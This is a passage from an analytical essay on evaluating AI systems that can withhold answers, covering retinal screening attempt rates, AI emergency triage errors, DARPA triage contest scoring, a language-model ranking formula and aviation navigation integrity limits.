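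The software's grade matched the eye doctor's exactly for 54.2% of the patients with a result, but for only 34.2% of all patients whom a doctor examined. These figures are for four grades of disease, so they cannot be compared with those for the two-way decision in the 2018 trial. Most of the disagreements were on the cautious side, with the software rating the disease too severe in 41.0% of the patients with a result and too mild in 4.8%.

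Other systems leave far fewer patients without a result. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that AEYE-DS, a newer system that needs one photograph per eye, gave a result for more than 99% of patients in three trials. Several authors work for the system's manufacturer, and the trials allowed repeat pictures and eye drops. In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, 99.8% of 1,996 pictures were readable without drops. A 2025 review, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, found higher unreadable rates, between 3% and 24%.

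A low share of unanswered cases isn't always good for patients. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a study at an Indian health centre where the software accepted all but four of 686 eyes, while human graders considered 50 of them unreadable, 21 because of cataracts. The software also detected only 26.5% of the eyes with diabetic swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients with unreadable eyes would have been better off with no answer and a referral than with an unfounded all-clear.

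A much larger Indian programme does refer patients if even one eye is unreadable, along with anyone who has disease above a set level. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 photographs from the programme's Google system, which had screened more than 600,000 people. Among the readable photographs, the software referred every case of the two most severe grades to a doctor.

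This safety requires many appointments. The software classified 947 of the photographs (20.9%) as unreadable and found at least moderate retinopathy in 674. Human graders could not read 596 (13.1%), so they could read at least 351 of the photographs that the software rejected. The developers had set a strict quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis. They note that each hospital could choose a different threshold, which would make sense, since a hospital with few eye doctors may not be able to see a fifth of its patients just because the software could not read their photographs.

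A referral also helps only if the patient goes. The review *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that in Rwanda, 51.5% of referred patients attended when they received an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for human graders. In a US trial with young people, 64% of those with abnormal results saw an eye doctor after AI screening, compared with 22% after an ordinary referral. If 51.5% of the patients referred in the 2018 trial had attended, an eye doctor would have seen about 94 of the 208 with the disease, or 45%, even with patients whose images were unreadable included in the referrals.

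Attendance may be lower still among people who are told only that their picture was unreadable, since nobody has told them that anything is wrong. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a screening project that advised such patients to visit the district hospital and telephoned participants a month later to ask whether they had gone. Without a check like this, a clinic that refers patients the system did not assess can't know how many of them have yet to go.

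### Who the unanswered patients are

An AI can have an attempt rate of 80% and an accuracy of 100% without assessing a single emergency. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are emergencies. The AI could correctly label 800 of the other patients "not urgent" and leave the remaining 200 blank, including all 100 emergencies. If it had spread its blanks evenly, with the same accuracy, it would have left only 20 emergencies blank. The overall rates are identical in both cases, and the difference appears only when the attempt rate is calculated for emergencies alone (0% against 80%).

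At the German hospital, the operators failed to get a usable picture more often for patients with severe disease. They got none for 37% of the patients with severe disease in the left eye and 32% of those with severe disease in the right, compared with 10.5% of all patients, though the difference for the right eye was not statistically significant. Hunfeld and colleagues report a sensitivity of 94.4% for severe disease, but that figure excludes everyone without a readable picture.

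The patients who got no result were also older, with smaller pupils and worse eyesight. The team analysed each factor separately, so severe disease may not be what spoiled the images. The cause hardly matters for a screening programme, because people with severe disease, whom it is meant to find, are still more likely to go unassessed.

The 2018 trial looks better in this respect, but it had few patients whose images the system could not read. Ten of these 33 patients (30%) had the disease, compared with 24% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues call these rates comparable, but the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 16% to 49%, so the disease could have been twice as common among patients with unreadable images.

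Missing results can also be more common in one group of people, regardless of how sick they are. In the Google system's Indian sample, 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 were unreadable, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Among the 73 patients whom the 2018 trial could not fully analyse, 47% were Black, compared with 28% of the rest. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two shares in only about one in a thousand trials. The software isn't necessarily responsible, because 40 of the 73 lacked the specialists' grading rather than a result from the AI.

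Some exclusions follow from a system's design. IDx-DR needs two pictures of each eye, which *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* identifies as a problem for patients who have only one eye. *Retinograd-AI* describes software that checks the quality of retinal images from people with inherited eye diseases. The software accepted 39% of the images from patients under 15 and more than 80% from those aged 30 to 50. It accepted 68% of the images from Asian patients and those of mixed ethnicity, compared with 80% from White patients. If a clinic let this software decide which images an AI could assess, children would be the least likely to get an answer.

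Publishing the attempt rate separately for each group would expose most of these gaps. Splitting it by severity is harder because someone has to examine the patients the system didn't assess.

### Errors among the most urgent patients

Wrong answers can be concentrated in the sickest patients in the same way. Many emergency departments rate patients on the Emergency Severity Index, from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. Under-triage, a rating that is not urgent enough, can delay treatment that a patient needs at once. Over-triage, a rating that is too urgent, takes staff and beds away from others. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which hospital staff got 32.2% of ratings wrong, but only 3.3% of all ratings were under-triage. About nine in ten errors were therefore over-triage, which cannot be seen from the overall accuracy of 68%.

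*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI systems on 10,030 emergency visits, using the urgency level that a triage nurse had recorded as the reference. The prompted system was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with instructions to do the whole task. In the rule-augmented system, a language model wrote the text, but a statistical model calculated the urgency level from the patient's age, sex, medical history and main complaint, then adjusted it according to a list of symptoms.

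| Nurse's level | Patients | Prompted: under-triage | Prompted: over-triage | Rule-augmented: under-triage | Rule-augmented: over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 | 67.1% | 0% | 85.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 4,872 | 10.4% | 6.8% | 40.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3,930 | 0.2% | 65.6% | 0.5% | 49.3% |
| 4 and 5 | 43 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 10,030 | 13.1% | 29.5% | 29.8% | 27.4% |

The prompted system under-triaged two thirds of the most urgent patients, although its overall under-triage rate was only 13.1%. These patients made up 12% of all patients but about 61% of those it under-triaged.

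A program that assigned level 2 to every patient would have matched the nurse in 48.6% of these visits, compared with 42.8% for the rule-augmented system and 57.5% for the prompted one. It would have under-triaged every level 1 patient, yet its overall under-triage rate of 11.8% would have been lower than either system's.

The size of the error also matters. The prompted system put nearly all the level 1 patients it under-triaged at level 2. It put only 1.9% of the level 1 group at level 3 or below, compared with 45.1% for the rule-augmented system. One of the team's separate written cases described a man with worsening back pain, weak legs and loss of bowel control. The prompted system listed a serious spinal cause and chose level 2, while the rule-augmented system called it low back pain and chose level 3.

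Heerschap and colleagues caution that a disagreement with the nurse is not necessarily an error. The nurses could see the patients and measure their blood pressure and other vital signs, and neither AI system had this information. A patient in shock may look like a level 2 case on paper. The 67.1% and 85.1% are therefore uncertain measures of the systems' reasoning, but the systems are no safer to use without vital signs. With so much information missing, a system could have withheld a level and referred the patient to a nurse, but both systems rated every patient.

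The rule-augmented system also had a version of the most dangerous fallback built into its inputs, because the statistical model treated any symptom not mentioned in a patient's record as absent. The system's results probably overstate its performance, since the team had fitted the model to the same 10,030 visits. On visits held back from the fitting, it matched the nurse's level 39.6% of the time.

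Results also varied by type of complaint. For acute neurological problems, such as seizures or slurred speech, the prompted system under-triaged 26.3% of patients and the rule-augmented system 58.3%, about twice their overall rates. This is partly because these patients were sicker, with 85% at level 1 or 2 compared with 60% of all patients. For injuries, the prompted system's rate was close to its average, at 14.2%, but the rule-augmented system under-triaged 48.6%, so its overall rate of 29.8% would be a poor guide to the risk at a hospital that treats many accident victims.

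The table omits some of the sickest patients because the team excluded people who seemed to have bypassed normal triage to get immediate help, for example with resuscitation, a blocked airway or severe active bleeding. This exclusion is sensible for a tool that advises patients before they reach a hospital, but those are the patients it is most important for a triage robot to find.

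## One combined score or several separate requirements

An evaluator can turn the counts into a decision in two ways. The first is to assign a value to every outcome and add up the values, which gives each system a single score. The second is to set a limit for each measure and reject any system that breaks one. DARPA mostly used the first method in its triage contest, and aviation authorities use the second for satellite navigation.

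### How DARPA priced a wrong report

In 2024, the year of Team Chiron's trial, DARPA deducted no points for a wrong field, so a wrong label for severe bleeding scored zero, the same as a blank. DARPA capped the number of reports at the number of casualties plus five to discourage guessing, but a team could still guess once about each casualty.

In 2025 DARPA introduced deductions. The last two columns convert them into the penalty weight w and the break-even confidence, w/(1 + w).

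| Finding | Correct | Wrong | Penalty weight | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding, respiratory distress | +4 | −2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Each body region | +1 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Each alertness finding | +2 | −2 | 1 | 50% |
| Heart rate, breathing rate | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The penalty for a wrong severe-bleeding label was too small to make leaving a blank worthwhile. With only two labels to choose from, a random guess is right half the time and gains one point on average. The deductions for wrong alertness labels discouraged guessing more. Chiron's network, which got 23 alertness labels right and 34 wrong in 2024, would have lost a net 22 points on them.

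For the final in November 2026, DARPA split the contest into four "gates", each testing one skill, and a lane in which robots worked with medics. The gates used two kinds of scoring formula.

### Subtracting half a point

At the first gate, teams had 15 minutes to locate casualties. Every five seconds, the scoring program counted the casualties found so far and subtracted half the number of false alarms so far. The score was the sum of these counts as a percentage of the maximum:

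score = 100 × sum of (found − 0.5 × false alarms) / (casualties × number of counts)

A casualty found early is included in more of the counts and so earns more points. With 20 casualties, finding one after three minutes earns four points, and a false alarm at that time loses two. After 12 minutes, a find earns one point and a false alarm loses half a point. A find always earns twice as much as a false alarm at the same time loses, so reporting a possible casualty gives a higher expected score than never reporting it if the chance that it is real exceeds one third.

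Waiting can be better still, because teams could not retract a report. Suppose a robot is 50% sure after three minutes that a casualty is real. Reporting immediately earns one point on average (half of 4 minus half of 2). If three more minutes of looking would settle the question, the robot would earn three points for a real casualty and avoid a false alarm, for an average of 1.5 points (half of 3).

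The score could not fall below zero, so a robot that reported only false alarms would have tied with one that reported nothing. A team whose points already added up to far less than zero could also guess without lowering its final score.

DARPA also capped reports again, this time without announcing the limit before the run. According to DARPA's *Interface Control Document Systems Competition Phase 3* (2026), each accepted report counted toward the team's limit. A team close to the limit could use a report on a false alarm and have none left for a real casualty later, so the sensible threshold for reporting was somewhat above one third.

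The second gate used the same formula for first-pass triage, in which teams had five minutes to put casualties into five categories, such as "urgent / hemorrhage" or "deceased". It is unclear which reports incurred the half-point penalty. DARPA defined them as "false positive reported casualties with incorrect triage assessment", which could mean wrong labels for real casualties or only reports of people who weren't there. Under one sentence in the rules, incorrectly assessed casualties add nothing to the score, but under the summary of the gate, false assessments reduce it.

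The difference determines whether random guessing would have raised or lowered a team's score on average. A random choice among five categories is right 20% of the time. With one point for a correct label, each guess would have lost 0.2 points on average if wrong labels lost half a point, and gained 0.2 if they lost nothing. The half-point penalty is the more plausible reading, because DARPA gave teams the casualties' positions and identity numbers in advance, which left wrong labels as almost the only errors to penalise.

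### Dividing by everything that could have been right

The third gate covered injuries, alertness and evacuation priority, with equal weight for each. The fourth covered heart rate and breathing rate. Both used this ratio:

correct / (correct + wrong + missed)

For alertness, evacuation priority and vital signs, the denominator is the number of assessments due, so the ratio is the overall correct rate. With 20 casualties, there are 60 alertness findings. A robot that reports 30 of them, all correctly, scores 50%, as does one that reports all 60 and gets 30 wrong. Because a wrong report scores the same as a missing one, a team should always guess to maximize its score.

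Even random guesses would earn 18 of the 100 points at the third gate without a single injury report, because they would be right about 28% of the time on alertness and 25% on evacuation priority. A heart rate counted as correct if it was within five beats per minute of the actual rate, so a program that answered "75" for everybody would have scored on every casualty between 70 and 80. The University of Pennsylvania network behaved similarly, tending to return a plausible average. DARPA made such guesses less likely to score by including casualties with different levels of activity.

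Injuries are different because a healthy body region enters the denominator only if a team wrongly reports an injury there. Suppose a team has r correct detections out of a denominator of n, and is considering one more region. If the region is injured, reporting it correctly raises the score by 1/(n + 1). If it is healthy, a report lowers the score from r/n to r/(n + 1). The penalty weight is the loss divided by the gain:

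w = (r/n − r/(n + 1)) / (1/(n + 1)) = r/n

So the penalty weight equals the team's own score on the other regions, which means the teams with the worst detectors have the least reason to be cautious. A team at 80% should report an injury only if it is more than 44% sure, while a team at 10% should report any injury it is more than 9% sure of.

### Benchmarks and the lane with medics

DARPA added some separate requirements to these scores. A team could win a gate's prize only if it met a minimum benchmark:

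| Gate | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Locating casualties | 60% found, with autonomous navigation at least 60% of the time |
| First-pass triage | 60% accuracy |
| Detailed assessment | 60% accuracy on evacuation priority |
| Vital signs | heart rate and breathing rate both correct for three casualties |

None of these directly limits the number of wrong reports. DARPA also didn't define "accuracy" for the benchmarks. If only attempted assessments counted, a team could have passed by assessing one casualty correctly and leaving the rest blank. The phrase "across field" in one table suggests all casualties counted.

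The lane with medics came closer to measuring how well the robots serve their purpose. Drones searched first, and medics entered after ten minutes. Some casualties had injuries that would kill them at a set time, and each counted as treated if a medic reached them early enough. The effect of a blank or a wrong label on the score therefore depended on how it affected the medics. Failing to report a casualty did not lower the score if a medic found the person anyway, and a false alarm mattered only to the extent that it delayed a medic.

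However, this measure made up only 20% of the lane's score. DARPA gave 25% each to locating patients and first-pass triage, and 15% each to evacuation priority and choosing the right people for the first evacuation vehicles. A team also got 15 bonus points if its machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the time. A robot that drove autonomously and reported nothing would have earned the bonus, plus up to 20 points for patients the medics found without help.

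The lane's scoring also gave teams a reason to invent values. DARPA did not score alertness or vital signs there, so invented values lost no points, but it gave no points for a casualty's evacuation priority unless the team had also submitted speech, movement and at least one vital sign.

DARPA awarded the $1.5 million grand prize to RoboScout, a University of Maryland team that had won only one of the four gates, for vital signs. The runner-up, DART, had won the other three, for locating casualties, first-pass triage and detailed assessment. DART had also finished ahead of RoboScout in 2025, by 728 points to 630. Under the final's rules, winning the most gates was therefore not enough to win the grand prize. The championship was a single run, so luck may have decided it.

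### A combined score for language models

The Intelligence Index, the overall ranking of language models by Artificial Analysis, also prices wrong answers, though less visibly. Its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, supplies 15 of the 100 points. With c as the share of questions answered correctly and i as the share answered wrongly, those points are

10 × c + 5 × (1 − i / (1 − c))

If a silent model scored zero on the other eight tests, its total would be the 5 points it gets here. Raschka (2026) lists a total of 26 for Mistral Large 4, a working model.

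The weights used to favour silence more. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that accuracy and the hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of version 4 of the index. A model that never answered would then have earned 6.25 points. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had the best net score on the knowledge test at the time, answered 54% of questions correctly, had a hallucination rate of 88%, and earned about 4.1 points. With today's weights, it would earn 6.0, more than a model that never answered.

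The formula still has a strange effect at the top. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 79% of the questions correctly and 12% wrongly, which is worth

7.90 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04

Suppose it learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of them ones it had declined before. It would know more and make no new mistakes, but it would earn

8.00 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00

The accuracy part rises by 0.10 and the other part falls by 0.14, because the denominator of the hallucination rate has shrunk. At this level, the index slightly rewards a model for declining a question it could have answered correctly, an effect nobody would have chosen deliberately.

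### Separate limits for aircraft

A pilot landing in cloud can't see whether the position on the display is right. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, therefore sets four requirements for satellite navigation:

- *Accuracy* is how close the position is to the truth, at least 95% of the time.
- *Integrity* is protection against an undetected misleading position. A position that is too far off must trigger a warning within a set time.
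- *Continuity* is the chance that a service that works at the start of an operation keeps working until the end.
- *Availability* is the share of time in which the service is usable.

The standards depend on the phase of flight. In a Category I landing approach, the pilot must see the runway before descending below a height of about 60 metres.

| Requirement | Cruise | Category I approach |
|---|---|---|
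| Accuracy, horizontal | 3.7 km | 16 m |
| Accuracy, vertical | none | 4 to 6 m |
| Undetected misleading position, at most | 1 in 10 million per hour | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Time to warn | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Interruption, at most | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million per hour | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Availability | 99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% |

A receiver calculates a bound on its error, because measuring the error itself would require knowing the true position. Ground stations at known locations measure errors in the satellites' signals, then broadcast corrections and estimates of the remaining uncertainty. The receiver combines these with the arrangement of the satellites overhead to estimate the standard deviation of its vertical error. It multiplies this by 5.33 to get the bound, called the "protection level". If errors follow a normal distribution,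 about one in ten million exceeds that level.

The receiver then compares the protection level with an alert limit, which is the largest error the operation can tolerate. For some Category I approaches, the vertical alert limit is 35 metres. With a standard deviation of five metres, the protection level is 26.7 metres and the receiver can guide the approach. With seven metres, it is 37.3 metres and the receiver flags its vertical guidance as unusable. The pilot then has to use another procedure, climb away or divert.

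This is a form of abstention and, like Chow's reject rule, it sometimes rejects usable results. For example, the receiver may flag its position as unusable when the actual error is only two metres. Integrity fails only when the true error exceeds the alert limit and the receiver gives no warning in time.

Two of the four requirements correspond roughly to rates in the count table. Availability resembles the attempt rate, and integrity limits something like the wrong-output rate. Continuity has no counterpart there, because the table doesn't show when the blanks occurred. A triage robot that fails before the medics set out may do less harm than one that fails after they have begun to rely on it.

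At the lower end of the availability range, a navigation service could be unusable for one approach in a hundred but misleading for only one in five million, a ratio of 50,000. Raising its availability from 99% to 99.999% would not allow it to mislead more pilots, because the two limits are separate requirements. DARPA's penalty did allow a trade-off, since it counted one false alarm as half as bad as a missed casualty.

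### One pair of systems under both methods

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on the same 1,000 patients. The selective system gets 380 right and 20 wrong, and the prolific one gets 830 right and 120 wrong.

| | Selective | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| No output | 600 | 50 |
| Attempt rate | 40% | 95% |
| Accuracy among attempts | 95% | 87% |
| Overall correct rate | 38% | 83% |
| Wrong-output rate | 2% | 12% |
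| Score at w = 0 | 380 | 830 |
| Score at w = 1 | 360 | 710 |
| Score at w = 4.5 | 290 | 290 |
| Score at w = 9 | 200 | −250 |

The prolific system has 450 more right outputs and 100 more wrong ones, so it scores higher if w is below 4.5. The selective system scores highest when w is between 4.5 and 19, and above 19 a system that never answers would outscore both.

Suppose the hospital instead requires an attempt rate of at least 80% and a wrong-output rate of at most 5%. It rejects both systems, because the selective system's attempt rate is too low and the prolific system's wrong-output rate is too high.

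The limits also give the developers of the prolific system a target, which the score doesn't. The system could withhold up to 150 of its 950 outputs and still answer 80% of cases. To get down to 50 wrong outputs, at least 70 of those 150 (47%) would have to be errors, compared with 13% if it withheld outputs at random. Whether this is feasible depends on how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

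### The case for a single score

Supporters of a single score can argue that the hospital has to choose a system. If it picks the prolific system, it accepts 100 more errors in return for 450 more correct outputs, which makes sense only if w is below 4.5. Whenever neither system is better on both counts, choosing one implies a similar limit on w, even if nobody states it.

Supporters of a combined score can add that it is better to state the trade-off between wrong and correct outputs openly, and that limits hide some odd trade-offs. Under the 5% limit, a system with 50 wrong outputs passes and one with 51 fails, even if the second gets 100 more patients right. Among systems that pass, 50 errors count the same as none. I find this a convincing objection to using limits alone, but an evaluator can avoid the second problem by giving the systems that pass a combined score.

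The last premise, that a single penalty describes the harm well enough, is much weaker. At DARPA's second gate, every wrong label carried the same penalty. Yet calling a casualty with severe bleeding "deceased" could leave that person to die, while calling someone who can walk "non-urgent / stationary" would do little harm. An evaluator can set a separate penalty for each kind of error, but then has to justify all of them instead of just one.

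A single score also lets a benefit to one patient offset harm to another, which some people reject on principle. This objection is weaker in triage, where medics already accept worse care for some casualties to save more lives overall.

### The case for separate limits

The argument for limits starts from the claim that some failures make a system unusable however good it is otherwise. This is clearly true of landing an aircraft, where thousands of accurate approaches don't make up for one that crashes into a hillside. It is less clear for triage, where a medic can often notice and correct a wrong label.

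Another premise is that people can set limits without knowing w, which is sometimes true. If the hospital's doctors have time to examine only 200 of the 1,000 patients, the system must attempt at least 80% of cases or somebody will go unexamined. The 5% limit has no such basis. Aviation authorities can derive a limit from an accident rate they consider tolerable, but nobody has agreed on such a rate for triage robots. The choice of limits may also determine which system wins, since raising the 5% limit to 12% would admit the prolific system, and lowering the required attempt rate to 40% would admit the selective one.

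The argument also assumes that doing without a system is acceptable when none passes. A pilot whose receiver is unusable can usually land elsewhere. A hospital overwhelmed after a disaster may have no such alternative. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are urgent, and the two systems divide them like this:

| | Right | Wrong | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, urgent | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Selective, others | 360 | 15 | 525 |
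| Prolific, urgent | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| Prolific, others | 745 | 110 | 45 |

Without either system, the doctors examine 200 patients in no particular order and find about 20 of the urgent ones. If they use the selective system and spend their 200 examinations on its blanks, they find about 25 urgent patients beyond the 20 it identified, or about 45 in total. With the prolific system, they can examine all 50 blanks and reach 90 of the urgent patients, with 150 examinations left for checking its labels. This assumes that doctors always recognise an urgent patient and that false alarms don't delay treatment. Even so, rejecting both systems looks like a bad mistake here, caused by applying limits designed for a hospital with a better alternative.

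Very strict limits are also hard to test. Showing by counting alone that fewer than two in ten million approaches are misleading would take about 15 million approaches, even if none of them were misleading. Aviation engineers therefore rely heavily on models of how satellites and signals fail, but no comparable models exist for a robot that looks at casualties through smoke.

### A procedure for reporting

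An evaluator can use limits to exclude systems that the people relying on them couldn't cope with, then use a score to rank the rest. Most of the work is publishing enough information for readers to redo the calculation with their own numbers.

1. Before the test, define the cases, the intended use and the limits, with a reason for each limit. Record what happens to patients now, without the system.
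2. Publish the number of correct outputs, wrong outputs and blanks for each finding, including runs that failed before they started. Give the reason for each blank, and separate inferred labels from observed ones.
3. Split all three counts by how urgent the patients were, and show under-triage and over-triage separately.
4. Describe the fallback: who deals with a blank, how soon, and how many blanks they can handle. Show how the display distinguishes "not assessed" from "nothing found".
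5. Apply the limits, allowing for chance. With 1,000 independent cases, a system needs at most 38 wrong outputs, not 50, to show with 95% confidence that its wrong-output rate is below 5%. If no system passes, compare the best ones with current practice before rejecting them all.
6. Score the remaining systems over a range of penalties, with silence as one of the competitors, and publish the penalties at which the ranking changes.

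If evaluators calculate a combined score before checking the separate requirements, the score can distract them from a failure that should have ruled the system out, such as giving no answer for any urgent patient.

Publishing a range of penalties in the last step also lets the people who bear the consequences choose w. For the invented pair, the hospital's doctors only need to decide whether the harm of one wrong label outweighs the benefit of four or five correct ones. Their answer may be different for a sprained wrist than for severe bleeding.
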